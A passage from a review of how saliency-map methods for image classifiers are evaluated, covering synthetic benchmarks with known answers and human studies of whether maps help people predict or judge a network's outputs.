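A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform map gets 0.25. There were three versions of the test:

- In GridPG, an existing test, the network processes the whole grid, and the four photographs come from different classes.
- In DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the other three can't affect its logits. The photographs at the top left and bottom right belong to the same class.
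- In DiPart, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each classifier uses only the cells over its own photograph. Neighbouring photographs can still have some influence near the borders.

The correct map in GridPG isn't fully known. In one grid containing two dogs of different classes, occlusion highlighted both dogs when explaining the class of one. The other dog affected the logit for that class, so the map may have been right even though it lost points.

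The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation scored almost perfectly on DiFull. This is weak evidence for them, because a backward signal can't pass through a connection that doesn't exist. On GridPG, their pixel-level maps put positive scores outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it.

Grad-CAM, by contrast, did well on GridPG at the final layer, but on DiFull it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the logit. Layer-CAM avoided this by weighting each cell separately. Occlusion did well on DiFull, while RISE did poorly in every version. RISE's random masks often reveal parts of several photographs together, so some of the attribution goes to pixels in the wrong photograph.

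Some of the apparent differences between methods come from the layer at which people apply them. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last feature maps, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the final layer, the two methods performed about equally well on GridPG. Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped, and on VGG-11, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps beat Grad-CAM, probably because blurring made positive and negative noise cancel out.

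Blurring also improved gradient times input on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalization, which recentres a layer's responses around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extends the tests to seven networks and reports very similar results for DiFull and DiPart. The main exceptions are Layer-CAM and the methods that send signals back to the pixels.

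A grid test can't check whether a saliency map highlights the right parts of the correct photograph. A map that gave every pixel in that photograph the same positive score, and zero to everything else, would get a perfect 1.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared two networks that should rely on different parts of the same image. They made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The objects and scenes came from datasets other than ImageNet, but both networks started as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Yang and Kim fine-tuned one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

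Without the pasted objects, the scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object classifier's fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing. A pasted dog should therefore get a higher score in the object classifier's map. Yang and Kim used three measures:

- Model contrast is the average score on the object in the object classifier's map minus the average score there in the scene classifier's map.
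- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene classifier's map gives the object a lower average score than the piece of scene it covers. Random regions give about 50%.
- Input independence uses a dog-shaped patch, adjusted so that adding it hardly changes the logits. The measure is the share of images in which the patch changes the average score of that region by less than 10%.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods, followed by SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two measures, although the gradient's contrast was low. Most other methods gave the dog-shaped patch a much higher score in over 80% of images, even though the patch had almost no effect on the network.

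In another experiment, Yang and Kim trained scene classifiers and varied the number of scene classes whose images contained the dog, from one to all ten. The dog is less useful for identifying the scene when it appears in more classes. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell as the number of classes rose, but the dog's outline still appeared in the guided backpropagation maps.

All three measures test for false positives, which are high scores on things that matter little. They can miss low scores on things that matter a lot. A map with the same score everywhere would get 100% on input independence, though its contrast would be 0.

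### Features the network has to use

A network can be highly accurate without using the feature its designers had in mind. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked an earlier set of images in which the background matched the label "dog" or "bird". A network trained on these images was accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both, so a map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

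To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of two bird species. They then altered every image that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. The species no longer predicts the label, so a network that labels over 95% of new images correctly must be using the watermark or its absence. The other alterations were blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise.

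They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch on photographs from Flickr, not ImageNet, and 70% of the networks passed the 95% threshold. For the networks that passed, they measured the share of each map's total absolute score that fell inside the area where the alteration could appear. A correct map has a share close to 100%, while a random map has a share equal to the fraction of the image that the area covers.

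None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) was consistently close to 100%. The best was a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients, which put an average of 69% of the score in areas that covered 40% of the image. The maps often showed a watermark that was present but did not show the importance of an absent one. SHAP also scored faint watermarks lower than obvious ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

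The measure is strict because weak scores spread over a large area add up. When the area covered 40% of the image and held 69% of the score, its average pixel scored about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside it, so a viewer might still notice the right place. Grad-CAM is also at a disadvantage on narrow stripes because its coarse grid makes the highlight spill over their edges.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone interprets a real network. Developers would train a network that has to use a known feature, and check that their chosen method highlights it.

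### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of cartoon-like birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because software draws the birds, it can leave out a wing and show the background behind it instead of leaving a grey patch. The researchers also removed random parts from half of the training images, so birds with missing parts were familiar inputs. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on the birds.

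They removed one part at a time, recorded how far the logit fell, and checked whether the map ranked the parts in the same order. The result, which they call correctness, is

correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2

where ρ is the average rank correlation, so a random order gets about 0.5. The overall score averages correctness with two other measures. Completeness checks whether the map identifies the parts that the network needs and leaves out the rest. Contrastivity checks whether maps for two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each.

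| Method | Overall, VGG-16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Correctness, VGG-16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are nearly tied on VGG-16, but on ResNet-50 Integrated Gradients is well ahead and RISE drops from third to last. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods miss parts because the parts are small, and Grad-CAM's grid is coarser on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16.

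The maps scored poorly on correctness throughout. On ResNet-50, a correctness score of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. The maps often identified the important parts but didn't rank them correctly. Like occlusion, removing one part at a time misses evidence that another part can replace, so the reference itself may account for some of the low scores.

### Where the rankings agree

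Grad-CAM does well when a test compares classes or networks, as in GridPG and the pasted-object experiments. It fails when similar features appear in two places and the network uses only one of them, as in DiFull and the masked VGG. Guided backpropagation passes DiFull but hardly responds to a change in what the network has learned, which is consistent with the proofs and randomization tests. RISE does poorly on the grids and on ResNet-50 in FunnyBirds.

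Integrated Gradients has the most contradictory results. Its pixel-level maps do poorly on GridPG, but it scores highly on FunnyBirds. Part of the difference probably comes from how each test adds up the pixel scores. FunnyBirds sums positive and negative scores over a whole wing or beak, which cancels much of the noise. GridPG counts only positive scores, so the noise remains unless the map is blurred first. Integrated Gradients may therefore be informative about a whole part of an object even when its individual pixels are not.

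### Do the results apply to ordinary networks?

The background of an artificial image can change the ranking of saliency methods even when the correct answer stays the same. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, placed identical artificial lesions on smooth random noise and on brain scans, and trained a small convolutional network on each set. The basic rule of relevance propagation did better on the scans, while PatternNet, another method that sends signals backward, did better on the noise. The plain gradient did fairly well on both. Each background had its own network, so some of the difference may come from what the networks learned.

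Designing the images does not guarantee a known answer, because a trained network may ignore some of the informative features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. They therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common colour. One part of the network gives 1 if a colour value exactly matches a target, such as 127, and 0 otherwise. Another part adds the results for red, green and blue and subtracts 2, so that only a match on all three gives a positive response.

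The correct map for this network is known exactly, but the network behaves unlike a trained classifier, whose filters don't usually respond to one brightness level and ignore the next. Zhang and colleagues present the test as a way to find failures. A single failure disproves the claim that a method works for every network of a given type, but a pass doesn't prove that claim or show how often the method fails on ordinary photographs.

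A failure is more likely to carry over to ordinary networks when they share its cause. An unmodified VGG-16 can weight positions differently, so Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place there too. The error may be smaller, because the classifier rarely ignores whole rows of cells. In ResNet-18, by contrast, Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull comes from the separate classifiers that the researchers added, since the ordinary network weights all positions equally.

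Rankings are harder to transfer, because they changed with the background in one experiment and with the network in another. Yang and Kim concede that success on their images doesn't guarantee success on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Their argument depends on the artificial test being easier, and it may not always be. For example, a faint stripe of noise may be harder for a map to show than a beagle on a lawn.

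## Experiments in which people predict the network's output

A saliency map can highlight the right pixels without helping a viewer understand the network. Researchers test whether maps help by asking people to predict the network's output. If the maps convey how the network works, people who have studied them should predict better than people who have seen only the photographs. The test doesn't require a known correct map, and researchers score participants on their predictions rather than on how convincing they find the maps.

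*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. It follows Hase and Bansal in distinguishing two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they know the output for one input and predict the output for an altered version of it.

### Maps that give the answer away

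In some experiments, participants see a saliency map of the image whose label they have to predict, so the map can reveal the answer. Colin and colleagues describe an extreme case, a method whose maps encode only the network's prediction. Such a method might highlight the left half of the picture for "kit fox" and the right half for "red fox". Participants who noticed the pattern would get every answer right without learning how the network tells the foxes apart.

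To prevent this, Colin and colleagues show maps only with the training examples. Showing maps during the test is closer to the situation of a user who wants to know why the network just gave a wrong answer, but it makes a good score harder to interpret.

### Cats, horses and relevance propagation

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC, in which one photograph can have several labels. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, looked at 14 new photographs without saliency maps and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven.

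With each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images from the training set and the network's result for each. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three and falsely detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 2 and β = 1, which Alqaraawi and colleagues chose over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred maps that follow the outlines of objects.

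Participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Showing the network's classification scores made no significant difference.

Both groups did worse than if they had answered "yes" every time, which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right, expecting it to succeed in 67.3% of cases when it succeeded in only 42.9%. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against comparing these three figures, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

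The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or the animal's outline. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and people mentioned the background and colour more often. This shift may not always help, because overall brightness and contrast can also affect a network's output but have no location to highlight. Maps for animals the network missed were of little use, since they usually showed hardly any evidence and couldn't show what was lacking.

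The choice of method may have limited the benefit. Sixt and colleagues found that this version of relevance propagation gives nearly the same map for different classes on VGG-16. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of how much other maps would help.

### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, studied errors on ImageNet and showed maps during the test. Online workers saw a photograph and its correct label, were told that an algorithm had misidentified it, and had to pick the algorithm's wrong answer from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

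The two experiments involved 150 workers in total. Workers in the map condition saw five maps together: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbation, which kept 20%, 40% and 50% of the picture visible.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 with maps, a different 100 without | The same 200 with and without maps |
| Workers | Could take part in both conditions | Took part in only one condition |
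| Accuracy with maps | 73% | 63% |
| Accuracy without maps | 81% | 73% |

Accuracy was lower with maps in both experiments. The second experiment is stronger evidence because differences between the photographs can't explain the result. Leakage can't explain it either, since leakage would have raised the accuracy of workers who saw maps.

Shen and Huang also sorted the network's errors by probable cause. In the second experiment, the largest group had 112 photographs in which the network had confused two classes that look alike. Workers' accuracy on these was 66% with maps and 84% without. Accuracy was also lower with maps (41% against 59%) on 18 photographs in which the network had probably relied on the surroundings, for example by labelling a bathroom without a curtain "shower curtain". When the network had used only part of the object or had labelled another object in the picture, workers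 with maps did slightly better, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

The random options may explain why people did so well without maps. If the network mistakes a kit fox for a red fox and the other options are a teapot, a canoe, a trombone and a bookcase, anyone can pick the red fox from the image's general appearance. Five maps that highlight or black out different regions could distract people from that clue. Shen and Huang suggest other reasons why the maps didn't help, including that they may not be accurate enough, that people may find the format hard to use, and that the methods may work poorly on images the classifier gets wrong. Because workers saw all five maps together, the experiments can't show whether any one of them would have helped by itself.

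### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tested counterfactual simulation by showing participants an ImageNet photograph and two copies with different parts hidden, then asking which copy VGG would more confidently assign to the original class. Participants answered ten such questions, about photographs from ten classes, first without an explanation and then with one.

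The 60 participants were engineering students, divided at random into three groups. One group saw Grad-CAM maps and another saw maps from I-GOS, which uses integrated gradients to search for a mask. The third saw structured attention graphs, which Shitole and colleagues had developed. Their software builds a graph in three steps:

1. It divides the photograph into 7×7 patches and searches for small sets of patches that by themselves give at least 90% of the network's original confidence.
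2. It picks up to three of these sets that overlap as little as possible.
3. It removes one patch at a time from each set and displays the confidence for every smaller set, stopping along any branch where the confidence drops below 40%.

For about 80% of the ImageNet validation images, the search found a sufficient set of ten or fewer patches; ten patches cover about a fifth of the picture. Some images had several such sets. In a photograph of a goldfinch, for example, three regions were each enough for a confident classification.

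Students with graphs answered an average of 8.6 of the ten questions correctly. Those with I-GOS maps averaged 5.4 and those with Grad-CAM maps averaged 5.3, close to the 5 expected from guessing. Students with saliency maps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, whereas those with graphs were more confident when they were right.

The test favours the graphs, because they show the network's confidence for partly hidden copies of the same photograph. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. Another 40 students tested reduced versions of the graphs. Scores were lower without the click function, but still significantly higher than with either kind of saliency map.

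A saliency map does not show how regions work together, which people need to know for this task. Suppose a network needs either both ears or the whole muzzle to recognise a beagle, and a map gives each ear a score of 2 and the muzzle a score of 4. One copy of the image shows both ears, and the other shows one ear and half of the muzzle. The visible scores add up to 4 in both copies, but the network can recognise the beagle only in the first.

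### Three tasks and a utility score

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 online workers and, after screening, analysed the data from 723. Participants had to pass a practice session and a quiz on the instructions. Each test also included a photograph they had just studied, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Each participant saw only one kind of map, and about 30 people saw each kind in each task.

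In each of the experiment's three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The five examples stayed available during the test, so participants didn't have to memorise them. A baseline group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that highlight visually conspicuous areas without using the classifier. If the control maps had helped as much as the real ones, the benefit could have come just from paying closer attention to the pictures.

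In the husky and fox tasks, the network had misclassified half of the photographs shown, so participants who simply named the animal would score about 50%.

The overall utility score combines the Utility-K ratios, which compare people's accuracy with and without maps, after 5, 10 and 15 examples. The published scores match the average accuracy over the three sessions divided by the baseline group's average. For Grad-CAM on the husky task, this gives

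(77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1) / (55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9) = 247.4 / 184.8 ≈ 1.34

The table gives the utility scores for all three tasks.

| Maps shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
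| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky task used GoogLeNet, trained on biased photographs so that it relied on the background, as in the original husky and wolf study. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than the baseline. On the leaf task, where the two plant families can't be told apart by their overall shape, the methods that did significantly better were the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

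Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes. Grad-CAM and occlusion show a large area such as a snowy background as one patch, whereas the gradient breaks it up into speckle. The leaf network seemed to rely on veins and edges, which are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid.

The fox experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, and no method did better than the baseline. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 5 percentage points, because with about 30 people per group and 21 answers each, chance alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of roughly 3 points. But none of the six scores was above 1.00, so the data show no sign of a gain.

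Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because participants who saw the control maps scored slightly below the baseline on two tasks and slightly above it on the third, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Deletion scores and utility

Colin and colleagues tested whether the maps failed on foxes because they were less faithful there, by comparing each method's utility with its deletion score. The deletion scores on foxes did not explain the failure. Across the tasks, methods with better deletion scores were no more useful and, if anything, slightly less so. The least useful methods on huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion scores and a third measure of faithfulness didn't predict utility any better.

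Faithfulness may still matter despite this result, because deletion may measure it poorly. Deletion scores favour sparse maps and depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The methods also differ in sharpness, resolution and speckle, which all affect how easily people can read a map.

A more direct experiment would vary only how correct the map is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) sets up such an experiment with graphs of data over time, placing a heatmap on each so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlaps the stretch that determines a simulated classifier's answer. Researchers could do the same with photographs by moving the highlight a known distance from the correct region.

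Colin and colleagues also considered whether the maps were too complicated, estimating complexity by how well each map compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and the fox maps weren't complicated enough to explain the failure.

### "Where" but not "what"

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a saliency map shows which part of an image the network used but not what about that part mattered. A viewer can easily see what mattered when the highlighted part looks very different in the two classes, such as snow in one and grass in the other, but not when it looks as similar as the ears of a kit fox and a red fox.

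To test this idea, they cut out patches around the highest-scoring locations in each map and compared the patches from the two classes using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS measures how different two images are from a neural network's internal responses to them, and its scores roughly match human judgements. They reported 1 minus the LPIPS score, so a higher value means that the patches look more alike.

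| Task | Similarity across the six methods | Did any method help? |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.241 to 0.309 | Yes |
| Two leaf families | 0.277 to 0.440 | Yes |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.378 to 0.410 | No |

Colin and colleagues found that greater similarity correlated strongly with lower utility, and suggest that maps may stop being useful above some threshold. A strict threshold doesn't fit their result on leaves, where the patches from Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, higher than for any method on foxes, but the maps still helped significantly. The correlation also comes from only three tasks, which differ in the network, the photographs and the kind of feature as well as in similarity. A simpler possibility is that the ResNet-50's mistakes on foxes don't follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

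*CRAFT* (2022) tests whether supplying the missing "what" information helps, using the same three tasks. Its method cuts photographs into crops, finds patterns that recur in the network's responses to them, and shows people the crops that best represent each pattern, along with maps of where the pattern appears. The utility scores were 1.53 on huskies and 1.15 on leaves, both higher than for any saliency map. On foxes the score was only 0.87, and an older method that also shows recurring patterns scored 0.78.

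Adding "what" information therefore helped most on the task where saliency maps already worked, and not on the task the hypothesis was meant to explain. The hypothesis could still be right, because a crop of an ear doesn't identify which property of the ear the network uses. But none of the explanations in these experiments made the fox classifier easier to predict.

### Repeating the experiment

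Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *VisionLogic*. They reused the design with new participants, 465 of whom passed the screening, and replaced the leaves with otters and beavers. Besides a baseline and a control, they tested CRAFT, the older pattern method and their own method, VisionLogic. VisionLogic picks out the few features that are enough to produce the network's answer. For each feature, it then blurs regions of the photograph until it finds one that the feature depends on.

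The results for CRAFT were very different this time.

| | Husky or wolf, earlier | Husky or wolf, Geng and colleagues | Foxes, earlier | Foxes, Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without explanations | 61.6% | 68.2% | 59.9% | 85.7% |
| Utility of CRAFT | 1.53 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

CRAFT's result on huskies fell from the best to below the baseline. Geng and colleagues had adapted the image sets and recruited people through a different website, so the study doesn't isolate the cause of the drop. Still, the change shows that a utility score can depend heavily on how researchers set up the task.

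VisionLogic's utility scores were 1.25 on huskies, 1.10 on otters and beavers, and 0.98 on foxes. Once again, no explanation improved predictions for the foxes. This is limited support for the earlier result because people without explanations already predicted 85.7% of the answers correctly, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.17.

Geng and colleagues also criticise the statistics of the earlier studies. The standard tests that Colin and colleagues used assume roughly bell-shaped data, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, and many participants in the new experiment were close to that limit. Geng and colleagues therefore used rank-based tests, and VisionLogic was still significantly better than the baseline on huskies.

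They didn't retest Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or occlusion, so Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 still depends on one group of about 30 people. The CRAFT result is a reason not to treat that score as a fixed property of the method.

### Who took part, and what they had to predict

Most participants were online workers or students. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful explanation for a novice may not be the most useful for an expert. An engineer who knows that Grad-CAM discards negative evidence might read its maps more cautiously than a novice who has just practiced on five cat pictures.

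The tasks were also simpler than ordinary ImageNet classification. Colin and colleagues used two classes at a time, and argue that any problem can be restated as one class against all the others. But the restated problem can be much harder. If the task is to tell red foxes from everything else, the mistakes can involve hundreds of classes, and the network may make them for different reasons.

Kit foxes and red foxes are also an unusual pair. Colin and colleagues wanted plenty of errors, so they chose two classes that ResNet-50 often confused. The failure on this pair shows that saliency maps can be useless for a standard ImageNet network, but not that they are for most of its 1,000 classes.

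Training was brief in every study. Colin and colleagues' participants saw 15 examples and spent about 5 to 8 minutes on the whole experiment, while Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants had up to 40 minutes. People who work with a network for longer might notice patterns that they can't see in a dozen maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies that last several days or weeks, in which participants can explore many classes and choose which images to examine.

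## Experiments in which people judge whether the network is right

People who use a classifier usually have its answer and need to decide whether to accept it. A saliency map might help them by showing that the network based the answer "beagle" on the lawn rather than the dog, but it might also make a wrong answer look well founded. Researchers test this by giving participants a photograph and the network's answer, with or without a map, and asking whether the answer is right.

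A participant can go wrong by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one, so accuracy has two parts:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of the network's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that people accept, and r is the share of wrong answers that they reject. An explanation that only makes people trust the network more raises a and lowers r. Whether it makes their judgments more accurate overall depends on p, which the researchers set when they choose the photographs.

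### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, analysed the answers of 320 lay participants. About half judged photographs from across ImageNet-1k, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs. The classifier was a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet-1k. Participants saw a photograph, the network's top label and the probability it gave that label, called its confidence score. Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three typical training images of the class, so they didn't need to know the class beforehand.

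One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups saw one addition:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map
- a map from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the photograph, judging by ResNet-34's own features

Nguyen and colleagues also tried the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

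The researchers used 450 photographs for each dataset. The network classified 150 correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial images, altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly. The researchers did not tell the participants about the alterations. Each group had 30 to 35 people, and each person judged 30 photographs. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
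|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Conspicuous-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar training images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the conspicuous-object map. The three kinds of map didn't differ significantly from one another, so a map of the classifier's evidence had no detectable advantage over one that ignores the classifier. The difference between two groups has a standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

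On Stanford Dogs, people were significantly less accurate when shown extremal perturbation maps or similar images than when shown the confidence score alone. The network was wrong about two-thirds of the photographs, so a person who rejected every label would have scored 66.7%, more than any group's average. Even without a map, participants accepted too many of the network's labels. On the adversarial dog photographs, adding a map or similar images tended to make people agree with the wrong label even more often. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the maps often highlighted a broad area of the dog's body without showing which feature identified the breed, while the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the right one.

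Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision were the participants in a repeat of the ImageNet experiment. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00% accuracy, and the six who used similar images averaged 76.67%. The groups were very small. No expert worked with the confidence score alone, so this comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

### Why the results on natural images look better

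The same experiment's results for unaltered photographs were more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 80.79% for the network alone, 84.79% for people with confidence scores, and up to 88.77% (with Grad-CAM) for people who also had a saliency map.

The figure for the network alone comes from accepting a label if the confidence score is at least 0.55 and rejecting it otherwise. This is the same task the participants did, although the researchers had picked the threshold that worked best on the ImageNet validation images. The network's classification accuracy is a separate figure, 73.31%.

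Leaving out the adversarial images, on which the network was always wrong, accounts for part of the improvement. The rest comes from weighting. Nguyen and colleagues had sorted the unaltered photographs by how well the confidence score matched the truth:

- Easy photographs were those the network got right with a confidence of at least 0.8, or wrong with a confidence below 0.3.
- Medium photographs had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6.
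- Hard photographs were those the network got right with a confidence below 0.3, or wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8.

The experiment used equal numbers of photographs from each difficulty level. Among the ImageNet photographs that fit these definitions, about 75% are easy and 8% hard, so the estimates weight the results by these proportions. With equal weights, people scored 73.17% with confidence scores alone and 73.88% with Grad-CAM. Weighting increased the difference from 0.7 points to 4.

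Most of the 4 points come from easy photographs that the network got right. People with Grad-CAM accepted 98.02% of these labels, compared with 92.23% for people without a map. Each percentage is based on about 100 answers, so the groups made roughly two and eight mistakes. On easy photographs that the network got wrong, the Grad-CAM group did slightly worse, rejecting 77.57% of the labels, compared with 78.64% for the group without a map. Grad-CAM seems to have made people more likely to accept correct labels without helping them find errors, though the increase in acceptance depends on only a handful of answers.

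All three kinds of map, including the conspicuous-object map, beat the threshold rule by about 6 to 8 points, while confidence scores alone beat it by 4. Some of the improvement may have come from drawing attention to the main object rather than from anything the maps showed about the classifier.

The weighted results for Stanford Dogs were less favourable to maps. The threshold rule scored 81.14%, and people scored lower than that with confidence scores alone and with every kind of map. People shown similar training images scored 82.88%, although these images had lowered accuracy in the full experiment.

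That reversal is easier to follow with acceptance and rejection separated. The table covers the unaltered photographs, before weighting.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.62% | 60.80% | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 59.38% | 77.85% | 39.47% |
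| Extremal perturbation | 86.67% | 60.31% | 79.03% | 32.48% |
| Conspicuous-object map | 83.77% | 60.42% | 71.17% | 46.18% |
| Three similar training images | 89.28% | 63.33% | 79.56% | 33.01% |

On images of dogs, extremal perturbation maps made people about 4 points more likely to accept right labels and about 9 points less likely to reject wrong ones. If the network is right half of the time, people's accuracy falls from 58.4% to 55.8%. If it is right 90% of the time and people behave the same way, their accuracy rises from 71.8% to 74.4%, although the maps are equally good in both cases. The break-even point is a network accuracy of about 70%. A person who accepted every label from the more accurate network would score 90%, far more than either group.

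In these experiments, the network is "right" when its answer matches the photograph's ImageNet label, but some of those labels are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues examined the medium-difficulty photographs that people shown similar images had misjudged, and considered about 63% of the labels debatable.

### Choosing between unnamed classes

Participants who recognise the object can judge a label without looking at the map. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) prevented this by hiding the class names. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, on ImageNet and CUB, a separate set of bird photographs. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. One of these, BagNet, adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and its map for a class shows the evidence from each patch.

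The studies used two tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the map for one unnamed prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw the maps for four unnamed classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The table gives the ImageNet results.

| Task and method | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
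| Agreement: predictions accepted, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Agreement: predictions accepted, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Distinction: correct class chosen, Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Distinction: correct class chosen, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Guessing would give 25% in the distinction task. With 50 participants, the 30.0% for Grad-CAM has a standard error of about 3 points, so it can't be told apart from guessing.

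The gap between 51.2% and 30.0% could arise if people choose the class with the neatest map and the network's top class tends to have that map. They would often be correct when the network is right, but when it is wrong, they would tend to choose its answer over the correct class, which is one of the other three options. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the network had predicted. With Grad-CAM, participants identified the predicted class in 48.0% of cases when the network was right and 35.6% when it was wrong, so the maps gave only a weak indication of the network's answer.

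BagNet's results suggest that people can struggle to interpret even faithful maps. BagNet predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so the maps contain exactly the evidence it uses. Participants could identify its prediction by finding the map with the most red and the least blue, but they identified it in only 46.8% of cases when it was right and 34.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look too much alike.

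In another version of the ImageNet studies, participants were told the photograph's true label, but the four options were still unnamed. Their accuracy with Grad-CAM fell slightly, to 49.2% when the network was right and 27.2% when it was wrong. Knowing the label may have led people to choose the map that best covered the object, which is not necessarily the map for the correct class.

### Do maps cause people to accept wrong answers?

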